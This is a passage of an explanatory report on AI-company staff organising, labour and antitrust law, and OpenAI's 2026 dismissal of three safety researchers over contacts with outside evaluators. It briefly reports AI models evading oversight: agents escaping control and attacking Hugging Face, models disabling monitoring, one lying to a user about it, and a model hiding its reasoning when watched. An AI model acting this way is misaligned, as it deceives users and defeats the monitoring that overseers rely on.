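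thezvi agreed that this would follow if every worried employee left, and thought Alexander's strongest point was that people should prepare for both plans. But each employee decides for only one person, and it is much less clear that one more resignation harms the fallback. thezvi also thought resignations plainly help to raise the alarm, and rejected the argument that it is fine to build something dangerous because someone else would build it anyway. He added that few people hold the full position Alexander was attacking.

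Some people come close to it. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, had already said on a podcast that nobody could work at Anthropic and be serious about safety (Shapira, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*).

Much of the disagreement is about how likely Plan C is to work. In an exchange that thezvi reproduces, Alexander gave a really good version of it a chance of more than 90%, which he reached by cutting his overall estimate of a 25% chance of catastrophe by more than half. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months. By Alexander's own account, the 90% applies to a much better world than he expects, so it is little guide to the value of staying at an actual company under competitive pressure.

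Vitalik objected on moral grounds, arguing that Plan C amounts in practice to the same thing as openly nationalist calls for America to win the AI race. In both cases, people who believe they are the good ones speed up so that they have time to do good before others arrive. People who are wrong about being good can reason the same way. He drew on Alexander's own earlier writing, which urged people to prefer methods that work better for those who are right, such as honest debate. Coxon had made a similar complaint about Anthropic.

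Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposed a way for a company to pause without losing its staff. One lab would announce a halt to its frontier training runs, and perhaps to smaller capability research too. It would move the affected staff to alignment and product work, and resume training if its pause did not lead others to pause. This removes much of the conflict that Alexander described, because a company whose pause failed would still have its worried researchers. Irving admitted that a conditional pause is in one way harder to get than a simple one. The company has to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about its competitors' behaviour, and companies rarely act on such evidence.

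The decision to quit or stay ought to depend more on the employee's job than it does in Alexander's definition of SURA. Coxon worked on pre-training, so by leaving he stopped contributing to work he thought was dangerous. A researcher who tests models for dangerous behaviour gives up useful work by leaving, unless they can do similar work elsewhere, as Joe Benton and Josh Engels did when they moved to the evaluator METR.

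The events of September also suggest that resignation works best when some colleagues stay, since Coxon's warning carried more weight once people still at Anthropic had backed it. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* treats loud objection inside a company and public resignation as parts of the same pressure, because companies fear that staff who come to see them as "the bad guys" will be harder to hire and keep. That fear gives employees leverage only while they still work there.

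### The coalition and Psst

The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff began as an informal side project. According to the New York Times report in The Irish Times, it aimed to create "stronger safeguards" and to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". The report names only Mishkin in connection with the group and gives no number of members, so its size and the extent of its support inside any lab are unclear. Mishkin had already left OpenAI when she announced the group. This made it safer for her to represent it publicly, but it also meant that no AI company risked losing the only named person as an employee.

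Alexander returned to the subject later in November on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that the SURA argument had put him in touch with organisers on both sides. The coalition was already supporting interested employees and looking into ways to do more. He vouched for the people leading the work on employee organisation but did not name them.

For people who would rather quit or blow the whistle, Alexander's contacts recommended Psst, a non-profit that gives legal advice to concerned technology workers. Staff can contact one of its lawyers confidentially through an encrypted messaging app. Psst can also help them seek a concession by threatening to resign, or find people who can teach them how to handle the press. Alexander warned that companies check how often each employee opened a leaked document, because someone agonising over whether to leak it probably reread it. He also considered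 it a classic mistake to complain internally first and then leak, since the company will connect the two. This advice is hard to reconcile with the Right to Warn letter, whose signatories were willing to use a company's own channel first if it was good enough.

### What the law protects without a union

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees in the United States the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection". Lawyers call this concerted activity. It includes two colleagues asking their manager for a change in working conditions, or one person speaking for others or trying to organise them. Employees don't need a union, an election or their employer's consent to do this.

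Alexander relies on this when he imagines at least two employees putting up a sign that reads "OpenAI Safety Union", or "OpenAI Research Council" if they find "union" too hostile. The company could not then lawfully dismiss them for belonging to the group or planning demands together. He is broadly right, as long as the demands concern their work. Employees would also have to set up and run the council themselves, because the same law forbids employers from dominating or funding an organisation that deals with them on behalf of staff.

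He does not expect the organisers to seek a majority vote or voluntary recognition. A majority union could make the company bargain, but mainly over pay, hours and working conditions. In First National Maintenance (1981), the Supreme Court said that Congress had not expected unions to become equal partners in running a business. OpenAI would therefore probably not have to bargain over which models to train, even if every researcher joined the union.

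The remedies are also weak for people this well paid. If the NLRB, the federal labour agency, finds that a company has fired someone illegally, it can order the company to take them back and pay their lost wages, minus what they earned elsewhere in the meantime. A researcher who found a similar job within a month would be owed very little. The NLRB does not normally impose fines.

Concerted activity is also no defence to a breach of confidentiality. Alexander argues that a union would have made OpenAI more careful before it dismissed three safety researchers in October. According to thezvi, OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the researchers deny being the source of a press leak. A union could have demanded the evidence, but it could not have stopped OpenAI from enforcing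 a lawful confidentiality rule.

### Supervisors and managers

The Act does not cover supervisors. A supervisor is anyone who can use independent judgement, on the employer's behalf, to make decisions such as hiring, firing, promoting, disciplining or assigning work to other employees, or who can effectively recommend those decisions. Supervisor status depends on this authority rather than on job title, so a "team lead" who only coordinates a project may be protected, while a "member of technical staff" who decides whom to hire may not be.

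Managers, who make company policy or have real discretion in carrying it out, also fall outside the Act because of a 1974 Supreme Court decision about Bell Aerospace. In 1980 the court applied this to professors at Yeshiva University, who lost the right to bargain as employees because they in effect decided what the university taught, how it graded and whom it admitted. But the court also said that professionals who use their expertise on projects assigned by their employer keep their protection. Most researchers and engineers at a lab are probably in that position.

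These exclusions are a problem for Alexander's plan. He argues that a company will want to negotiate if a dozen top researchers threaten to walk out, whatever the law says. But the employees with the most legal protection are often easier to replace, and the dozen people a lab would least like to lose probably include several team leaders, whom it could legally fire for organising. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, the Anthropic team leaders who backed Coxon, might well count as supervisors.

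Success could also backfire. If a research council won a real say over what the lab builds, its members' role would start to resemble that of the Yeshiva professors, and the company could argue that they were now managers.

### When safety counts as a working condition

On a cold day in January 1959, the furnace failed at the Washington Aluminum Company's machine shop in Baltimore. Seven workers without a union walked out, and the company fired them. In 1962 the Supreme Court ruled for the workers. It did not matter that they had no union or that they left before making a specific demand, and a court did not have to decide whether walking out was wise. This case is the best support for Alexander's idea that a handful of AI employees could stop work without a formal organisation. But the workers were protesting the cold in their own workplace, while an AI researcher worried about extinction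 would be protesting a danger to everyone rather than poor working conditions.

A second Supreme Court case, Eastex (1978), gives some protection to employees who campaign on issues beyond their own workplace. Employees at a paper products company in Texas wanted to hand out a newsletter that urged colleagues to oppose an anti-union measure in the state constitution and criticised a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage. Their employer controlled neither issue, but the court still protected the newsletter because employees can try to improve their position as employees through politics as well as by dealing with their employer. AI staff could rely on Eastex when campaigning for a law to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. But the court added that some causes are too loosely connected to employees' interests to be protected, and the case concerned leafleting, which doesn't interrupt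 anyone's work.

In a 2004 case closer to AI safety, the NLRB considered nursing home employees in Orchard Park, New York, who had called a state hotline because the building was too hot for the residents. It ruled that the call was not protected because the employees were concerned about the residents' conditions, not their own. A researcher who warns that a model could hurt the public is in much the same position. Alexander concedes that lawyers probably would not treat the end of the world as a working condition, since it would damage everything else just as badly.

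He therefore suggests demands that address both safety and work. The most promising one concerns recursive self-improvement, because a company that automates AI research also automates its researchers' jobs. Staff who want notice, retraining or a limit on how fast the company replaces them are having an ordinary labour dispute, even if some of them mainly want to slow the technology down. Such a demand could also attract colleagues who don't worry about extinction.

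The table applies these cases to demands that Alexander suggests and to a worldwide pause. The last column is a prediction, since the older cases did not involve AI.

| Demand | Connection with the employees' own work | Likely protection |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on replacing researchers with AI | Direct | Strong, including for a strike |
| Fair procedures for discipline and whistleblowing | Direct | Strong |
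| More staff for safety teams | Workload of people on those teams | Good if employees argue from workload |
| Outside evaluators with staff-level access by a fixed date | Slight | Doubtful |
| Disclosure of how the company divides its computing power | Real for researchers who cannot get enough of it, slight for others | Mixed |
| No switch to a less monitorable kind of model | Real for staff whose job is monitoring models | Doubtful for most staff |
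| A worldwide pause | Shared with everyone else alive | Weak, especially for a strike |

How employees express a concern also matters. In 1953 the Supreme Court ruled that the broadcaster Jefferson Standard could fire technicians who had distributed handbills attacking the quality of its programmes. The technicians were in a labour dispute with the company at the time, but the handbills did not mention it. A lab could use this ruling against staff who called its product a threat to humanity without linking the warning to a dispute about their work.

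### What strikers risk

A company cannot fire people for a protected strike over working conditions, but it can hire permanent replacements under a rule dating from the Supreme Court's 1938 Mackay Radio decision. Replaced strikers who offer to return without conditions keep a right to be recalled when a suitable job opens, although the wait may be long, so Alexander is not quite right that the company can then fire them because their jobs are filled. If workers strike because the company broke labour law, for example by firing an organiser, it has to give them their jobs back even if it has hired replacements.

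A company can fire workers who strike without legal protection. Alexander accepts this but thinks it matters little, because good researchers are worth tens of millions of dollars each and a mass dismissal would be a public relations disaster. That may be true for a large group of researchers whom a lab badly needs. But Google fired dozens of people over Project Nimbus despite the publicity, and OpenAI dismissed three well-known safety researchers in October.

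Many AI staff would probably rather refuse to work on a dangerous model, and carry on with their other tasks, than stop work altogether, but this has less legal protection than a full strike. In 1946 a federal appeals court ruled against Montgomery Ward employees who stayed at work but refused to process orders from another of its sites, where workers were on strike. The court said that employees could strike, but could not stay in their jobs and take their wages while choosing which tasks to do.

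### Why companies fear agreeing to slow down

Competition discourages any lab from slowing down alone. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections (Rodriguez, *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, 2026). Labs could avoid this problem by slowing down together, but the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to train smaller models, or to release them later, would limit what customers could buy.

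The government has brought a case over slower research before. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay the development of equipment to control air pollution. The carmakers settled without a trial and agreed not to conspire in this way. Their alleged motive was the opposite of the one AI companies would have, but good motives offer limited legal protection. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The court held that arguments that competition itself is dangerous should be made to Congress.

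A court might be more lenient toward a narrow safety standard than toward an agreement to cap progress, especially if companies could meet the standard in different ways. The possible penalties would still make company lawyers cautious. Companies can be fined $100 million or more, executives can go to prison in the worst cases, and private parties can sue for three times their losses.

Companies can lawfully ask the government together for new rules, so the Pacing the Frontier statement was fairly safe legally for executives. A company can also decide on its own to slow down, which is one attraction of Irving's conditional pause. The company would need to be careful with the conditions, because a public promise to stay paused if named rivals also pause might look like an invitation to make a deal.

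### The union exemption and how unions lose it

Workers who agree not to sell their labour below a certain price are also restraining trade, and courts once used the Sherman Act against unions. Congress responded with the Clayton Act of 1914 and the Norris–LaGuardia Act of 1932. In the 1941 Hutcheson case, the Supreme Court read these laws together and held that a union is exempt from antitrust law as long as it acts in its own interest and does not combine with groups outside the labour movement.

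Allen Bradley (1945) shows how a union can fail the second condition. To get more work for its members, a union of electrical workers in New York City made agreements with local contractors, who promised to buy equipment only from manufacturers that employed its members, and with local manufacturers, who promised to sell only to contractors that did. Over time, the union and the employers together shut out manufacturers from other cities and controlled prices. Union members got more jobs and better pay, and their employers got a protected market. The Supreme Court said the union could have lawfully taken many of the same steps on its own, but it lost the exemption by joining with businesses to control the market.

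In the Pennington case of 1965, the court added that a union loses its exemption if it agrees with one group of employers to impose particular wages on their competitors. A small coal company had accused the miners' union and the large mining companies of using high wages to drive smaller mines out of business. A union may decide on its own to ask every employer for the same terms, but it can't promise one employer that it will do so.

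### Two staffs refuse to build the same model

Alexander's main example is a looped transformer, a model that passes its internal calculations through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything, so it can do more of its reasoning where nobody can read it. Written reasoning is already an imperfect guide to how a model reasons. Rodriguez reports that GPT-6 Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it.

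Suppose OpenAI's leaders order staff to build a looped transformer, and a group of employees refuses. Sam Altman tells them that Anthropic will build one first. The group then asks a similar group at Anthropic whether its members would strike if Anthropic tried. If they say yes, neither company has to worry that the other will get ahead, even though Altman and Dario Amodei have not agreed to anything. This holds at least as long as both groups can carry out the threat.

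Legal protection depends on what each group does. OpenAI's employees have a reasonable claim to it if they strike against their own employer because the new model would make their monitoring jobs impossible or speed up the automation of their work. Their claim is much weaker if they say only that the model is bad for humanity, and weaker still if they stay at work but refuse to work on that one project.

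The promise between the two groups raises the antitrust question. If the promise concerns their working conditions and they make it without management, it resembles the cooperation between unions that the exemption allows. If its only purpose is to keep a product off the market, a court might decide it has too little to do with employment for the exemption to apply. Alexander accepts that his example may "straddle the border of legality".

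Involving the executives would make the antitrust problem much worse. If Altman privately encouraged his staff to call Anthropic, or Amodei signalled that he would welcome the threat, the employers could use the two groups to make the deal that antitrust law forbids them to make directly. That would be close to Allen Bradley. If OpenAI's leaders gave in on condition that Anthropic's staff imposed the same limit on their own company, it would be close to Pennington too. A written agreement signed by both companies would not solve the problem, because courts are most willing to exempt such agreements when they deal with pay, hours and working conditions.

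This undermines one of Alexander's main arguments for organising. He recommends it even to people who trust their company, because staff can make deals when "executives' hands are tied". But the more a deal looks like something the executives wanted and couldn't do themselves, the less likely the exemption is to cover it, so the plan is legally safer at a company where leaders oppose it and staff have to force the change.

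Alexander would welcome even borderline cases. He thinks that AGI might arrive before a lawsuit ended, that the publicity would be good and that any penalty would probably be mild. He may be right that a full trial would be slow, but a judge who decided that this was not a labour dispute could order the groups to end their pact much sooner. The organisers would also be the ones sued. It would be safer for each group to set its own limits and announce them publicly, without promising the other anything. Each company would then have less assurance about its rival, but the arrangement would be harder to attack as a conspiracy.

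Alexander says that even a lawful pact would leave Meta, DeepSeek and everyone else free to build the model. He hopes the pact would give the industry a standard to adopt, or the government a starting point for rules.

### What existed by December 2026

The coalition was supporting employees and Psst was advising them. Google's American staff could join the Alphabet Workers Union, and DeepMind's London staff were waiting for their recognition ballot. At OpenAI and Anthropic, a staff union was still a proposal. The pact over looped transformers was also still a proposal, and nobody had announced a strike over a model's design.

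American AI staff would be starting from low union membership. Andrias reports in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* that about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, and only 1.3% in professional and technical services, although nearly 70% of Americans approve of unions. The usual explanation is that technology workers are well paid and identify with management. Andrias cites research suggesting that these workers' idealism can also lead to collective action when they feel their company has betrayed it. KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) cites AI and the work of US immigration agencies as new reasons for technology workers to organise.

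Events at Meta support Alexander's advice to begin with jobs and working conditions. In May 2026 employees there started a petition against a programme that recorded their computer use, including mouse movements and keystrokes, to train AI models. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that more than 1,600 had signed by mid-June. The petition drew far more people at one company than the Pacing the Frontier statement did across the whole industry, although the two asked for very different things and many Meta employees may never have seen the statement. One Meta worker in London changed their name on internal platforms to "Union Rep" and began recruiting colleagues to a British union.

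Automation may soon weaken the organisers' position. In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, Lovely expects AI researchers to lose their leverage before everyone else does, and Alexander thinks this could begin in 2027. The NLRB took a year just to investigate the dismissals of Google's organisers, so the legal process may be too slow to help AI staff who wait until their employer can replace them.

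## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information. The three say they followed the rules as they understood them, and that OpenAI's reasons were a pretext. OpenAI has not published its evidence. California's AI whistleblower law covers reports to managers and government officials, but not conversations with outside evaluators.

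### What the three worked on

Korbak and Balesni were best known for their research on monitorability, the extent to which people can follow what an AI model is doing and why. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and people who read it can sometimes catch a model planning to misbehave. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, the two led a paper arguing that companies should preserve this ability. Wang was a co-author, as were leaders from four frontier labs, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Hindustan Times' reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation.

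Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe their jobs in more detail in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to the company's safety committees. Korbak had been studying why chains of thought had become less informative in models like GPT-6 Astra, and was the technical contact for METR, the evaluator that investigated how OpenAI's models came to hack Hugging Face in July. Balesni, a founding member of the safety group Apollo Research, tested models for misalignment and helped with the same investigation. Wang had led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute and co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases. They write that she also coined the term "pacing", and that 394 OpenAI employees eventually signed the July statement.

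The three had been open about their views, and thezvi collects some of their posts from before the dismissals. Balesni put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%. Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

### From a leak inquiry to the dismissals

In the summer of 2026, some AI company staff were discussing models that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid building them. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI messaging channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him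 to talk to Greenblatt, and that he then gave Greenblatt a copy without company secrets.

Greenblatt was also connected to OpenAI that summer through METR, which had hired him on contract to help read the records of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt through OpenAI's internal messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. People at OpenAI disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property away from outsiders, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access.

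On 1 September The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused", but said he feared a race to build models that nobody could monitor. Within weeks OpenAI opened a leak inquiry. Its security staff called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. Some of the three had set those messages to disappear. California restricts employers' access to employees' personal messages but makes an exception for misconduct investigations, so the request was not obviously unlawful.

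About a week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.

### The letter and OpenAI's reply

The three researchers published their letter on 8 October. They asked OpenAI to keep its recent promise to embed outside auditors, and not to make its models harder to monitor while it still relied on monitoring for safety. They also asked it to let staff raise concerns freely and to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

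OpenAI replied the next day in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It agreed that preserving monitorability would take a commitment from the whole industry, and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. But it stood by the dismissals, saying its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond anything in the letter.

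OpenAI and the three researchers it fired agree, at least in public, about what the company should do, but disagree about why it fired them. thezvi points out that OpenAI would have endorsed the recommendations whether or not it meant to follow them. He suggests watching whether it writes the clear rules the researchers asked for, which would be harder to fake than an endorsement.

### The accounts side by side

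| Issue | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with METR and Greenblatt | Talking to METR was Korbak's job. Balesni kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details. Neither shared company secrets. | The three broke policy more than once, and the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. |
| Signal | Disappearing messages are normal security practice in Silicon Valley. | OpenAI had not approved Signal, but its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. |
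| An executive's email | Wang had access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it. She opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive within minutes. | The access itself was not a problem. |
| The article in The Information | None of them was the source, and the article damaged their own work. | OpenAI opened a leak inquiry, but its public statements do not accuse the three of talking to reporters. |
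| The further breach of trust | They had heard a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which nobody at OpenAI had raised with them. | It was significant, and the company will not describe it. |

The accounts conflict most over METR. Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally and without details, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. Balesni told a similar story, according to KJZZ, saying OpenAI told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct to Fortune but did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. Both accounts could be partly true if OpenAI found several violations and the managers who did the firing mentioned only one. But two of the three researchers say OpenAI gave them much the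 same reason, so their outside contacts probably mattered a good deal.

OpenAI had approved at least some of those contacts, so the important question is what the researchers shared. Permission to help METR understand the Hugging Face attack would not necessarily extend to discussing Astra's design. Balesni's proposal was about model design, which OpenAI was trying to protect. Someone can remove every technical detail from such a proposal and still reveal, by warning against a design, that the company is considering it. This may not have happened, and some of the messages that might have settled the question no longer exist. Many careful people use disappearing messages, so their use doesn't suggest guilt, but the missing messages make either side's account harder to prove.

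OpenAI's comment about the email is puzzling. Wang says the company told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's inbox. She had asked nearly a year earlier for the access to end, and says the executive's messages arrived mixed in with her own. If OpenAI had no problem with the access, it must have objected to something she did with it, but it has not said what. Its records should show which messages she opened and whether she forwarded any.

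The researchers' denial that they leaked to the press is plausible, because they wanted rival companies to agree on limits to opaque designs, and a story suggesting that OpenAI already had such a design made agreement harder. But a secret can also reach a reporter through someone who only meant to discuss it with another researcher. Greenblatt denies passing on anything confidential.

OpenAI may have good reasons not to describe the further breach of trust in public. An employer that accuses former staff of something specific can face a defamation claim, and a detailed explanation might reveal more of the secret. Neither reason explains why it would not tell the three researchers privately what it was accusing them of. They say it never gave them a written explanation.

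The contacts that OpenAI investigated grew out of the researchers' safety work, so the dismissals had some connection to that work even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company would have fired employees for the same conduct if they had been less critical of it. They would need to see the rules OpenAI had in September, its investigation file, and what happened to the other people it interviewed.

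### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported. Both had worked on the superalignment team, and Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Sam Altman five months earlier.

Aschenbrenner said he had sent board members a memo warning that the company's security was too weak, and that human resources had given him a formal warning for it. thezvi discusses this account in *OpenAI #8*. The alleged leak was a document he had shared with three outside researchers. He called it harmless brainstorming, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. OpenAI said the concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal.

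In both cases OpenAI accused safety researchers of sharing too much with people outside the company, and the researchers replied that they had shared nothing sensitive and had annoyed their managers. But Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him exactly which action it dismissed him for. thezvi thinks giving him that reason made OpenAI look worse and may have influenced how it handled the 2026 dismissals. If so, OpenAI learned to give fewer reasons, which makes it harder to check whether a dismissal was fair.

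### The case for strict handling of sensitive information

OpenAI could be right to enforce strict rules even if all three researchers acted in good faith. Its model designs are valuable to competitors and foreign governments. Weeks before the dismissals, police arrested a man for allegedly bugging sensitive meetings at the company, Free Press Journal reported. A leaked design can also make AI more dangerous, because if a company learns that a rival has gained an advantage from an opaque model, it has a reason to build one too. Pachocki raised this worry about The Information's article, and the researchers had the same worry.

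Anthropic also restricts what outsiders can learn. When it gave METR's staff access similar to an employee's, it told its employees to share most information with them but not model architectures, because the risk of a leak was high. An employee who decides alone that an outsider can be trusted takes that risk for the whole company, and managers can't check what the employee shared if the messages are automatically deleted.

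This argument depends on employees knowing the rules. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the researchers say the company was writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation during the work. OpenAI could show who is right by publishing the relevant rules with their dates, without saying anything about the three researchers.

### What California law protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects some whistleblowers at frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping control and injuring someone. It does not cover contractors. Jacob Coxon, who trained models at Anthropic, probably would not have qualified.

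The employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

1. The company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.
2. The company has broken SB 53's other rules, for example by not following its own published safety framework.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

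An employee with reasonable cause is legally protected even if they turn out to be wrong. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the group said the company's framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were for models that could act on their own for long periods, and that this one had shown no such ability in testing. But it also said it had no definitive way to measure that ability (Fortune, 2026). An OpenAI safety researcher who shared the watchdog's reading could probably have reported the release with legal protection.

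Covered employees can make protected reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and share reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

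### How the law applies to the three researchers

Korbak and Balesni were almost certainly covered employees, since they tested models and investigated a serious incident. Wang probably was too, because work on safety cases involves assessing risks.

Their best legal claim would rest on what they told people inside OpenAI. Korbak says he warned for months that the company was losing its ability to monitor AI agents, and he believes it fired him for this. Balesni took his proposal to a board member and an executive. The law might protect these conversations because both men were talking to people who could act on the problem.

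It is less clear whether what they said met the law's definition of danger. A general warning that models are becoming harder to read may not be specific enough, especially if it concerns a design that nobody has built. A warning tied to the Hugging Face cyberattack would be much stronger, because OpenAI's agents had just escaped control and carried it out. Pachocki's public agreement that monitorability was getting worse would help show that the researchers' belief was reasonable. It would also help OpenAI, which could argue that it had no reason to punish people for saying what its own chief scientist was saying.

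SB 53 almost certainly does not protect what the researchers told METR or Greenblatt. METR is not a government authority, and its staff are not OpenAI employees, even when OpenAI has invited them in. An employee who passes information to an outside evaluator therefore depends on the company's permission, and the two sides disagree about what OpenAI permitted. A federal trade secrets law similarly gives immunity to people who disclose secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of the law, but not to people who tell an evaluator.

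The researchers could lose on the METR conversations and still win the case if a court found that their internal warnings had contributed to the dismissals. OpenAI would then have to show that the information policy was the real reason, and might have to reveal at least some of what it has kept private.

Taking the same concerns to the attorney general would have been legally much safer than discussing them with METR. In November 2026 the attorney general's office sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored its own internal policies, and says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. Investigators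 who get so little from a company have good reason to want to hear from its safety staff. But a prosecutor's office cannot give a researcher quick technical advice from people who understand the models, as METR could.

### Federal, New York and European rules

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and a bipartisan group of colleagues introduced in May 2025, would protect whistleblowers across the United States. It would cover employees and contractors who report serious dangers, even if the company had broken no law. It would also cover reports of security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology, which is close to what Aschenbrenner says he warned the board about. The Act would protect reports made to federal officials, to Congress or within the company, but it too leaves out reports to outside evaluators.

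Neither chamber appears to have voted on the bill. If it does not pass by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It has no whistleblower protections of its own, but employees in New York can rely on the state's general whistleblower law. That law is broader than SB 53 in some ways. It protects any employee, and many independent contractors, who tell a supervisor or a public body about a practice they reasonably believe is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

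The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, and the European Commission's AI Office runs a confidential reporting tool. The directive protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees, and it can protect people who go public in the limited circumstances described earlier. An engineer in Paris could use these rules against an American company that broke the AI Act, but they would probably do little for someone OpenAI dismissed in San Francisco, because national courts in Europe enforce the ban on retaliation.

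### What companies publish about their own rules

Of the five leading Western labs, only OpenAI had published a full whistleblowing policy by late January 2026, according to AIWI. SB 53 requires large developers to tell covered employees about their rights and to have an internal reporting channel, but it does not require them to publish their whistleblowing policies.

OpenAI's published policy would not have settled this dispute, because it forbids unauthorised disclosure to outside groups like METR, and the researchers say OpenAI had authorised what they did. Clear written rules on working with evaluators would have helped them more than another reporting line, because they were mostly trying to do their jobs, not to report wrongdoing.

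### Evidence that colleagues became afraid to speak

Most of the evidence for a chilling effect comes from the three researchers. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations or to raise safety concerns. He is well placed to hear this, but he has an interest in the dispute, and frightened colleagues are more likely than others to contact him. Former OpenAI employees made similar arguments. Pamela Mishkin, of the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, wrote that the dismissals would discourage dissent and weaken the labs' promises about outside evaluators.

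thezvi noticed that people still at OpenAI had not commented on the dismissals at all. In September some of them had publicly supported Coxon, who worked for a competitor, so their silence about three of their own colleagues is striking. Fear would explain it, but so would legal advice, or simply not knowing what the investigation had found. Some may have believed the company.

After the Journal published its investigation, Wang said she worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. The article also reports that OpenAI had disclosed two cases in which its models disabled monitoring systems while carrying out tasks. In one of them, Astra lied to the user about it. Auditors often need employees to tell them where to look for such incidents, and even auditors based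 in the company's office could miss a lot if staff answer only the questions they are asked.

SB 53 requires OpenAI to show its directors internal safety reports every quarter, so they are better placed than anyone to find out whether employees have stopped speaking up. A sharp fall in the number of reports after October would suggest that employees have, though many of the concerns that colleagues used to raise in ordinary conversation would never have appeared in those reports.

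## Whether staff pressure changed company policy, autumn 2026

On 2 October 2026, the day after news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Curi reported that a small group of elite researchers had "extraordinary influence" inside OpenAI and other leading companies. An OpenAI investor told Axios that AI chief executives had to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best scientists.

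Staff very probably influenced Greg Brockman's decision not to give a second $25 million to a pro-AI political group. It is harder to tell how much they affected OpenAI's support for state safety bills, or the access that OpenAI and Anthropic promised outside evaluators. In November, anonymous sources said that many employees at both companies thought their newest models were too dangerous to release.

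### Brockman's second donation

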